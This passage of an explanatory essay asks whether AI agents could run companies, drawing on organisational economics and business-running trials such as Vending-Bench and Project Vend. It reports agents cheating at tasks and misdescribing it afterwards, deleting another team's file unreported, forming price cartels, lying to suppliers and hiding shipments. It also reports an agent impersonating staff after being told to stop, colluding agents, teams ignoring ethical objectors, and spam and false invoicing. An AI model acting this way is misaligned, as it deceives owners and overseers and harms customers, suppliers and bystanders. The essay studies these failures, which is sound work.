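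Luis Garicano gave another reason for layers in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Expertise is expensive, so a company teaches most of its staff to handle common problems and has them pass unusual ones to someone who knows more. If each clerk meets one problem an hour and passes on 10 per cent of them, and each of those takes the manager half an hour, one manager can support 20 clerks. If the clerks learn to solve half the problems they used to pass on, the manager can support 40.

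AI changes both sides of Garicano's trade-off. Sending problems to a central expert becomes easier, which favours control from the top, but so does giving each clerk expert advice, which favours decisions at the bottom. So it isn't clear that AI would centralise companies, but in both cases AI answers the hard questions that used to go to a human manager.

### Reading everything the staff write

A company with 10,000 staff who each write 5,000 words a day in emails, messages and reports produces 50 million words daily. A chief executive who read for eight hours at 250 words a minute would get through 120,000 words, or 0.24 per cent of the total. Reading everything would take 417 people, who would cost about $133,000 a day at $40 an hour.

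A model could read it all for much less. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is about 555,000 words for its recent models, so 50 million words is about 90 million tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so the day's reading would cost about $720, or $180,000 for a year of 250 working days. If the number of tokens is about the same for Google's models, the reading would cost roughly $135 a day with Gemini 4 Hydrogen and $23 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at Google Cloud prices.

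Those figures cover only reading. Output from Fable 5.2, which includes its reasoning, costs $40 per million tokens, so one token of reasoning for every ten it reads would add $360 a day. Rereading text the system has recently stored costs only $0.20 per million tokens, or about $18 for the whole day's writing.

But present models can't take in all of this at once. A model's context window is the amount of text it can work with at one time, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. The day's 90 million tokens are about 98 times that. The obvious solution is to have 98 copies each read one portion and write a summary of, say, 9,000 tokens, or about 5,000 words. The summaries would then all fit into the window of one more copy at the top.

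This arrangement is a hierarchy of the kind Radner studied. It has two layers, where a large company may have six or more, but the top copy still works from summaries that amount to only 1 per cent of the text. It can miss a warning that none of the 98 readers included. Unlike a human executive, who can seldom check what each layer left out, the top copy can open any of the original documents within seconds or have every reader search again for something specific.

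A model also loses what it has read once the text leaves its context window, unless it or other software saves notes and retrieves the right ones later. Poor memory has been a practical problem for AI systems that ran shops. A human executive remembers far less of what they read, but can usually recall last year's disastrous product launch without looking it up.

The advantage is modest for small companies. Marlow's forty people would write 200,000 words a day at the same rate, and the owner could read 60 per cent of that. A model could read all of it in one go for about $3, but the owner talks to the staff every day and probably already knows most of what matters. The gap between what an AI and a person can read grows with company size, so the information argument for an AI chief executive is strongest for the largest firms.

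### Copying, merging and scaling a chief executive

The fullest account of where these advantages might lead is *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines companies in which AGIs do all the work, including management. He was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such companies would operate. His example is Google, with an AI replacing its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

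Copying comes first. The AI executive could take over from all of Google's 30,000 or so middle managers by running copies of itself. The copies could plan every product, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation, all following one strategy. Companies could copy whole teams that had worked well together, too. (Patel also expects copies to be free of conflicting interests, a separate claim about loyalty.)

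The second part of the account is merging. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", keeps sending out specialised copies and taking back what they have learned. It might do this by using written summaries, exchanging the models' internal representations directly, or editing the values that store what a model knows. Every customer conversation would then improve the central AI's judgment.

Scaling means spending more on computing for more valuable decisions. Patel suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar, which would simulate possible futures and compare thousands of strategies before choosing one.

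Copying already exists in some form, since companies can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for. Merging is much further off. Today's agents mostly share what they learn by writing it down for one another, which is quicker than a meeting but loses detail in the same way. Patel's essay suggests that this loss may be useful, because having to compress a message into words forces the sender to work out what matters. Sotala cautioned in 2012 that nearly all of the advantages apart from hardware and copying depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and that nobody knew how easy that would be.

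The $100 billion is harder to justify. It about equals the 2024 net profit of Google's parent company. Patel thinks it would buy millions of hours of strategic planning. If it bought ten million, each hour would cost $10,000, which pays for about 140 million words of output at Fable 5.2's prices. So either Patel had a far more expensive kind of thinking in mind, or the money would buy far more hours than the essay suggests.

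In either case, the spending makes sense only if more thinking keeps producing better decisions. In one of Patel's examples, the AI considers buying eBay and simulates how the American competition regulator would respond. Running the simulation a thousand times would help the AI account for chance events, but if it had misunderstood the regulator, every run would contain the same mistake. Major strategic decisions depend heavily on this kind of understanding.

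### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a more basic difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place. This knowledge is scattered among many people, changes constantly and does not fit into the statistics a planner receives. He concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about conditions elsewhere.

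The same is true inside a company. Marlow's warehouse manager may know that one builder pays late every January but always pays in the end, or that a certain driver will take an extra pallet if someone asks nicely. None of this appears in the 200,000 words a day, so a system that reads all of them will still lack this information.

One reply is that if AI agents answer the phones and take the orders, they will learn about the builder's habits directly instead of through reports to head office. Patel expects copying an AI to pass on even the skills that people find hard to put into words. *The Automatic Corporation* similarly argues that in human companies, people at the top lack detail from the ground and people on the ground can't see how their work helps the whole company, while software could use both kinds of information. The essay suggests that this gap in information is why companies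 become less productive per employee as they grow. It cites a pattern in which output rises with the number of employees to the power of 4/5, so doubling the staff raises output by only about 74 per cent. That explanation is a guess, and large companies have other problems that could produce the same pattern.

The reply works well for phone calls and web orders, but less well for a fitter who can hear that a pump is about to fail. Companies could install microphones and cameras, or ask the fitter to explain, but staff have little reason to explain the things that make them hard to replace.

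So Hayek's objection is stronger against giving an AI the fitter's decisions than against giving it the chief executive's. Executives of large companies already depend on figures and summaries, so they lack much of the local knowledge that an AI in the same post would lack, though the AI would also miss informal conversations. A company could let an AI decide which factories to close while fitters still make the decisions about the pumps.

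### Profit and loss as an outside check

An AI executive with all the information it requested could still pursue a bad plan very efficiently. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes companies as learning at two levels. Managers and software inside the company plan quickly and in detail, but their plans may rest on wrong assumptions. The second level is the market, which delivers profits, losses and sometimes bankruptcy. This feedback is slow and contains very little information, but a company can't escape it by having a clever plan.

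To show how little information bankruptcy provides, Branwen imagines a business that gets no other feedback. It makes millions or billions of decisions over many years, then gets a single yes or no that doesn't show which decisions were responsible. Internal planning is far more efficient, and Branwen points out that large companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as where to send a fleet of drivers. But these companies still need the outside test of bankruptcy to keep their plans tied to reality.

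Patel accepts this, and gives it as a reason why one giant AI-run company might not take over the whole economy. As a company grows, its internal measures of success can drift away from what customers want, and it may take a long time to find out. Fast AI makes this worse. If a company makes decisions 100 times faster but its customers and creditors respond no faster than before, it will make 100 times as many decisions before it can learn from their response that it was wrong.

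The market's selection among companies might become more powerful, though. Branwen argues that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that companies have the first two but cannot copy themselves, because a new branch with new people may be nothing like the original. Patel answers that AI-run companies could copy themselves, since their staff and much of their know-how would be software. A successful one could then spread much faster than any human company has. But if most companies ran copies of the same few models, they would differ less, and the market would have fewer alternatives to choose from when those models were wrong.

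Profit and loss also measure only whether a company makes money. If Marlow earned more after its owner stopped reading the AI's proposals, the market would reward the change. It would penalise an owner who read every proposal and so brought out new taps ten days later than competitors.

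## Whether companies staffed by AI would be free of office politics

Sotala claimed that a custom-built mind would have advantages in speed and information, and also the advantage of working for a single purpose, while human staff also pursue their own aims. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what these private aims cost companies, and their models show fairly exactly which of those costs AI staff could remove, and under what conditions.

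### What private aims cost

Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the basic agency problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A manager who owns all of a company and spends $10,000 of its money on a nicer office bears the whole cost. If the manager sells 80 per cent of the shares, the same office costs them only $2,000, so they are more likely to want it. Jensen and Meckling identified three costs of this conflict of interest: what owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring the owners, and the losses that remain despite both.

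Staff who share a result have a similar problem with one another. Suppose five Marlow fitters split their earnings equally. Any of them could bring in another $60 by working an extra hour, and would do it for anything over $20. But the fitter who worked it would get only a fifth of the $60, or $12, so nobody does, and the group misses a net gain of $40. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if nobody can observe individual effort, no way of dividing all the earnings among the team solves this. One remedy is an outside owner who keeps the money when the team misses its target.

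Office politics in the narrow sense is closest to what Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called "influence activities" in a 1988 paper, meaning efforts to sway a decision for one's own benefit. Bidding for budget is a typical case. Suppose the heads of Marlow's tap and pipe divisions both want a new machine, the owner can afford only one, and winning is worth $20,000 to either head in bonus and standing. In a simple model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each head then does best by putting in $5,000 worth of working time, a quarter of the prize. The odds are still even, but Marlow has lost $10,000 of management time. With ten heads bidding for the same prize, it would lose $18,000.

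Each head has reason to exaggerate, so the owner may buy the wrong machine, which may do more harm than the lost time. Markus Glaser, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Zacharias Sautner studied the budgets of one multinational conglomerate in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). When spare cash came in, more powerful managers got more of it, and their units then performed worse. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a company can gain by ignoring useful information, for example by promoting people on seniority, because staff then have no reason to lobby.

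### Cheaper coordination and the size of firms

These costs also help limit how large companies grow. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because buying each piece of work on the market also costs money, since someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce the contract. A firm therefore grows until organising one more piece of work inside costs as much as buying it outside.

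Suppose chrome-plating a tap costs $9.50 whoever does it. Marlow would spend another $1.50 on dealing with an outside plater, or $2 on managing its own plating shop, so it buys the plating for a total of $11 instead of doing it in-house for $11.50. If AI staff halved the cost of managing the shop, in-house plating would cost $10.50, and Marlow would open the shop.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel uses Coase's theory to predict much larger companies, which could copy the skills they need instead of paying another firm's markup. But AI could also reduce the cost of dealing with suppliers. If it cut that cost from $1.50 to 25 cents for Marlow, buying would cost $9.75 in total, and Marlow would keep its plater. The theory predicts larger firms only if AI lowers the cost of managing by more than the cost of buying, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

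### Staff that all want the same result

Shulman (2010), an AI-risk researcher, gives the most radical account of staff without private aims in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. A whole brain emulation would be software that models a particular human brain closely enough to behave like it. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, somewhat as ants do.

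Shulman described how a company might produce staff it could trust. It would save one version of an emulation and test copies of it in staged situations until their loyalties were clear. It would then run as many copies as it needed, delete each one before experience could change its values, and replace it with a fresh copy of the saved version. Copies with identical, stable motives could cooperate even where no law or contract required it. Shulman argued that in a competitive market, groups like this could outbid emulations that cared about their own survival.

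In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general, not just brain emulations. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a "copy clan" of near-identical programs with a common goal would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. Patel applies this to companies and concludes that copied managers would pursue only the company's profits.

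Such staff would remove most of the costs in the Marlow examples. A fitter who valued the team's earnings as its own would work the extra hour, because $60 is more than $20. Two division heads who cared only about Marlow's profits would give the owner honest figures and accept the decision.

But the argument works only if the copies share a goal, and even identical copies may not. Two copies of a self-interested manager would each want the machine for its own division, as two people would. Shulman's emulations cooperate because they care about the group, and copying only makes that attitude easy to reproduce.

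Language models already fit part of Shulman's description. Each session can start from the same stored model, and a company can end it at any time. But an AI that runs a business for years has to rely on saved notes, and those notes can change how it behaves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents working together can gradually come to interpret their task in a way nobody intended. So a company may have to choose between letting its AI managers keep notes and having them stay exactly as it tested them.

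Coordination would still take effort even if every agent had the same goal. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, analyzes the economics of teams whose members want the same thing but know different things. Someone still has to decide who tells whom what. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport. Neither agent is pursuing its own interests, but the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. They also cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from this kind of miscoordination.

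### What happens when copies have separate interests

Researchers have begun to put language models into small artificial organisations. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a game that closely resembles Holmström's team. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it puts in. Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if all five put in everything, and with 20 if none puts in anything.

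In the simplest version, all five agents were copies of the same model, with no manager and no way to communicate. The last column is calculated from the average contribution.

| Model | How often copies contributed anything | Average contribution | Average tokens after a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 26.0 |
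| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 | 25.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 | 20.0 |

Five copies of Qwen Plus did as badly as five selfish strangers, and even the best group got only 60 per cent of the possible gain. These figures are rough, and when Seyedin and colleagues ran silent groups again for another experiment, Gemini's copies contributed only 55.5 per cent of the time. When the copies could send public messages, Claude's contributed all 20 tokens, and the average rate of cooperation across the six models rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

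The game also produced influence activities when the agents elected a manager who could reward and punish the others. When the post was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen made private deals over it, such as offering favours for votes. When it paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made deals too, Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns, and only GPT-4o still made none.

The experiment doesn't refute Shulman, because all six models are old by the standards of December 2026 and the game gave each agent its own tokens, which a company need not do. But it suggests that separate budgets and paid posts can bring back office politics among otherwise identical agents. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science (2025)* reports the same pattern more widely, with conflict and manipulation appearing when agents have conflicting goals or compete for scarce resources.

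Agents with separate interests can also cooperate against their owners' wishes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents acted as rival producers who each chose how much to sell, knowing that more supply lowers the price. The agents tended to cooperate when they had the chance, though the results depended on the model and its instructions. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews similar experiments in which agents with competing profit goals divided up markets, but notes that many involved only two agents under fixed rules. The same tendency could be a problem inside a company, because one agent can't usefully audit another if the two cover for each other.

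### Organisations that leave out the objectors

The experiment closest to a real company, reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gave its agents a common goal. Shen and colleagues built an AI consultancy and an AI software team. In the consultancy, agents played managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Its ten assignments were based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, such as a bank raising its profits through discriminatory lending. The researchers compared each organisation with a single agent doing the same job, and scored the results for business value and for ethics, using the rules Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

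With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy scored 0.55 higher than the single agent on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused the work more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether the consultancy or a single agent had produced them found a gap in the same direction.

The teams' ethical lapses seem to have had two causes. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. When an agent raised an ethical objection, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software team, one agent had written a more balanced plan but approved a colleague's, which spread as much misinformation as possible.

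Leaving a colleague off the emails resembles office politics, although no agent here had a career to protect. The business results improved, so an owner who cared only about profit would have had little to complain about. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 different organisations, and those with the best combinations of business value and ethics often consisted entirely of agents with the same attitude to ethics. This supports the claim that unity of purpose makes an organisation more effective. It also means people may lose a safeguard, since a member of staff who objects to a plan can be hard to ignore in a human firm.

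The result varies with the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy shrank to 0.045 and the business advantage to 0.06. In one of the two software tasks, the ethics gap did not shrink. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, and GPT-5-mini's organisations did worse than a single agent because the model often failed to send emails in the right format.

### Agents that cheat at the task

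A single purpose helps the owner only if the agents pursue the purpose the owner gave them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

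Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A human colleague might do this to look productive, and although the agent had no reputation to build, the harm to the other team was the same.

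Even the lowest rate adds up over a long project. If a project has 50 tasks, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case of cheating is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33 per cent. At 8 per cent per task, the chance is about 98 per cent.

Telling agents not to cheat helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. In four models, anti-cheating instructions increased it. Asking agents about their conduct afterwards is also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models all took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute,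 and described this as wrong less than half the time when asked. The institute treats its figures as minimum estimates because the AI it used to detect cheating can miss cases.

Human staff cheat too, and no comparable figure exists for them. Employers do have one new advantage with AI, much as Shulman foresaw. A company can put AI models through dozens of staged temptations and then, in effect, hire a thousand copies of the one that passes, which it can't do with human applicants. This advantage depends on the model behaving at work as it did in the tests.

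### A thousand managers with the same blind spot

Copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes, so a company staffed by them can also lose more at once. Suppose a bank has 1,000 branches, and each branch manager has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a new kind of loan. If the managers err independently, about 50 will get it wrong, and almost always between 30 and 70. If they are identical copies that respond identically to the same case, there is a 95 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

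Both banks average 50 errors, so if each error costs $100,000, either bank can expect to lose $5 million. The bank with human managers can plan for a loss of about that size. The bank with copies will probably lose nothing, but it might lose $100 million, which could bankrupt it.

Real copies fall between these extremes, but even a weak tendency to err together matters when there are many managers. If the managers err independently, the number of errors has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of about 7. The standard deviation rises to about 69 if the errors of any two managers have a correlation of only 0.1.

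Using models from several companies would help less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Agents that discuss a question can also talk one another into a mistake, because their training makes them agreeable. Reid and colleagues suggest having agents vote before they see one another's answers and assigning one agent to disagree. A company that follows this advice gives up some unity to make better decisions.

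Copies may also be slow to replace a bad leader. In the game that Seyedin and colleagues designed, groups made up of copies of one model held 27 elections and never voted the manager out. Mixed groups changed managers in 8.3 per cent of elections, but they mostly passed the post between two models instead of finding a better manager.

### The owner's side of the problem

Sotala's claim holds up only for conflict among the staff. AI agents have no mortgage and no career, so a company that gives them one shared goal, and no budgets or salaries of their own, can probably avoid most of the lobbying that Milgrom and Roberts described. This may be harder for large companies. They set targets for each division partly to learn which divisions are doing well, and an agent with its own target has a reason to exaggerate.

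The conflict between managers and owners that Jensen and Meckling described could get worse. Patel concedes this and expects an "intensified" agency problem between AI staff who know everything about the company and shareholders who know roughly as little as they do now. Monitoring a manager who knows more than the owner is already expensive, and it would cost more if the manager had read every document in the company and the owner had read none.

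Office politics does owners some good, because rivals inside a company have reasons to expose each other's mistakes. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) that an organisation can learn more from two people who argue opposite sides than from one who tries to be neutral. When Marlow's division heads fight over the machine, each will point out flaws in the other's forecast. If one AI runs both divisions, the owner gets a single consistent account and has no rival manager to ask for a second opinion.

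The AI's developer also influences what the staff will do. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", in which a company hands its judgment to a system whose limits another company has set. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compared versions of Llama from before and after Meta trained the model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less likely to change its recommendation when the business context gave it a legitimate reason to. An owner can change a human manager's incentives with a new contract, but can't use one to change the values a developer trained into a model.

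If owners have to spend more on supervision as the company grows, that cost would, in Coase's terms, set a new limit on its size. Even if Marlow's AI could run the plating shop very cheaply, the owner might still prefer an outside plater, whose prices are easy to compare with its competitors'. An owner who stopped checking the AI's work would avoid the cost of supervision, and the company could keep growing.

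## What happened when AI systems were put in charge of businesses

Since early 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real. The agent has to do everything from choosing products to answering complaints, often for months, so these trials are directly relevant to the second step of Sotala's argument, that almost any business might run better under an AI. Andon Labs, a start-up that studies how AI agents behave when they run organisations, conducted most of the trials. People owned all the real businesses and usually did the physical work.

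### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, published their first simulation, *Vending-Bench*, in February 2025. An agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for its vending machine's site, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The Decoder reported that a run took about 2,000 interactions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with cash and stock worth about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried the same task ended with $844. But results varied widely between runs. In one, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had failed, then reported the continuing daily charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

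Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which keeps the $500 and the daily fee but is harder. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over several runs.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either side of Astra's average, so the gap of about $970 could be luck.

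Both are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Gemini 4 Carbon made 26 per cent of that. The $63,000 is an estimate of what is possible, and an ordinary shopkeeper might make much less. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month up to September, and at that rate models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. Assuming a constant rate over five years is unreliable, and some models have improved faster. Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35, and Grok 4.7 with $10,537.

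Computing costs don't hold the models back. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the cost of a simulated year as $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol, which still made $14,428. No person would manage even one vending machine for $104 a year. Under the cost rule for automation, an owner could therefore accept many poor decisions from GPT-6 Sol before a human manager became the better choice, at least for a business this small.

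Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. It recalled Andon Labs' paper on the simulation, including the detail that each product has a set price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as possible test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, so it paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs said that this timidity explained only part of the low score. Fable might behave more boldly or more carelessly in a real shop, so its score is a weak guide to its performance there.

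The gap between people and models was larger in *Mini Amusement Parks* (2025), a simulation by another company, Skyfall. The player builds rides and shops, hires staff and sets prices in a small theme park, and has to learn from limited experience what visitors want. People did 6.5 times as well as the best AI agents on the easy setting and 9.8 times as well on the medium one. Unlike running a vending machine, the game requires the player to plan a layout, which language models of the time were bad at. Those models are also about a year old, and the rise in Vending-Bench 2 scores suggests that newer ones would do better.

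### Price-fixing and lies to suppliers

In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, and each keeps its own earnings. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

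Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day in total. If all charge $2.15, each sells ten and makes a profit of $6.50. If Sol charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it makes $0.64 on each of the 30 bottles, or $19.20. Opus's actual water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation, then matched its price. Sol complained to the simulated management that Opus had broken the agreement and should be punished. The management answered every report with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

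Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in the September games either. The three models that did not collude all made less in the arena than they had made alone, and GPT-6 Sol's balance was 27 per cent lower. Competition is supposed to reduce earnings in roughly this way, and the cartels were an attempt to avoid that.

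The September models lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

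Lying saved Opus 5.5 money on its orders, but GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three without ever lying. An owner who looked only at bank balances could not have told whether the agent in charge was lying.

### Project Vend: an office shop that gave its goods away

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into the real world in the spring of 2025. In the first phase of Project Vend, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and handled deliveries.

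The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25 per cent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers, and kept giving discount codes to anyone who argued for one. At one point it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

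Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs could help with ordering or restocking for a fee when an agent asked. Without the fee, the agents' accounts would have left out a large part of the cost of running a shop.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better software for tracking stock and customers, and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Seymour Cash was less useful. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, perhaps because it was also a Claude model and had the same tendency to please.

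The agents also had large gaps in their knowledge of the law. Claudius was ready to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Late in 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let its reporters use a similar machine in its newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5, and forged a board document to overrule its AI boss. The machine lost more than $1,000. Anthropic's staff had teased Claudius, but many of the reporters were trying to break the system. Any real business whose prices depend on an AI's replies would attract some customers who try to do the same.

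In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's office had done so well that it became "a bit boring", and that people couldn't do much better. Petersson has a company to promote, and nobody seems to have run the same shop under a human manager for comparison. The claim may still be right, because an office shop has few customers and a limited range of goods, so there isn't much left to improve once the agent stops giving things away. In Andon Labs' own simulation, a good strategy could earn nearly four times what the best model does. Both claims can be true if the office shop is easier to run than the simulated business.

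### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent named Luna. It gave Luna a budget of $100,000 and took on a three-year lease. Over the lease, the budget comes to about $2,800 a month, less than one full-time worker earns at the city's minimum wage, so the shop needs substantial sales to stay open until the lease ends. Luna hired human staff, one of whom later lost their job.

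An agent that runs a shop with employees decides who gets work and how they spend their day, a power Claudius never had. The employees do all the lifting, cleaning and serving. But Andon Labs remained responsible for the lease and the employees, because an AI system can't legally sign a lease or employ people.

Andon Labs also put an agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. The café took in about $5,700 in its first weeks and was still unprofitable in November. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes excess stock and badly timed orders. According to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, Mona also made commercial deals and held events, and lost money on one event in return for publicity.

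Mona's most worrying behaviour was emailing alcohol licensing officials under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that they would answer a human name faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same thing under another employee's name, without that person's consent. Mona might have read the instruction as applying only to the first name, or it might have judged that getting the licence quickly was worth disobeying for.

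Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the café, so nobody's livelihood depends on Mona's judgment alone. The company says the café is a controlled setting for finding out how agents fail, not a commercial venture. The café could therefore keep losing money for as long as Andon Labs wanted to study the failures, whereas an ordinary café would have to replace its manager or close.

Some customers presumably come to Mona's café because an AI runs it. If so, the café sells more than it would if every other café on the street had an AI manager too.

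### Taking over a business that already exists

A large company that put an AI in charge would already have products, customers and staff. The nearest thing to a trial of that situation is Skyfall's agent Steve-001, which runs three small businesses that Skyfall bought. Monthly revenue has risen by 127.7 per cent at one and fallen by 3 per cent at another. Skyfall bought the third too recently to judge its results.

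The large rise is the best commercial result from any of these trials, but it is hard to interpret. An agent can raise revenue without raising profit, for example by spending more on advertising than the new sales bring in. Small businesses also have good and bad years for reasons unrelated to the manager. A buyer who picks a neglected business can often improve it by making obvious changes, and a competent human buyer might have made the same ones. People at Skyfall, not the agent, own the three businesses.

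Another agent started with a working product and did worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent using that model took over a simple iPhone app for 24 hours with $350, full control of a computer and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. It made some sound improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 to 66 users and brought in no revenue. The total loss was $447, of which only about $100 came from the agent's budget.

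### When the instruction is to make as much money as possible

Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None of them made any. The agents sent 2,797 unwanted emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and wrote to them so aggressively that one complained in public. Qwen 3.8 sent so much mail that its email providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

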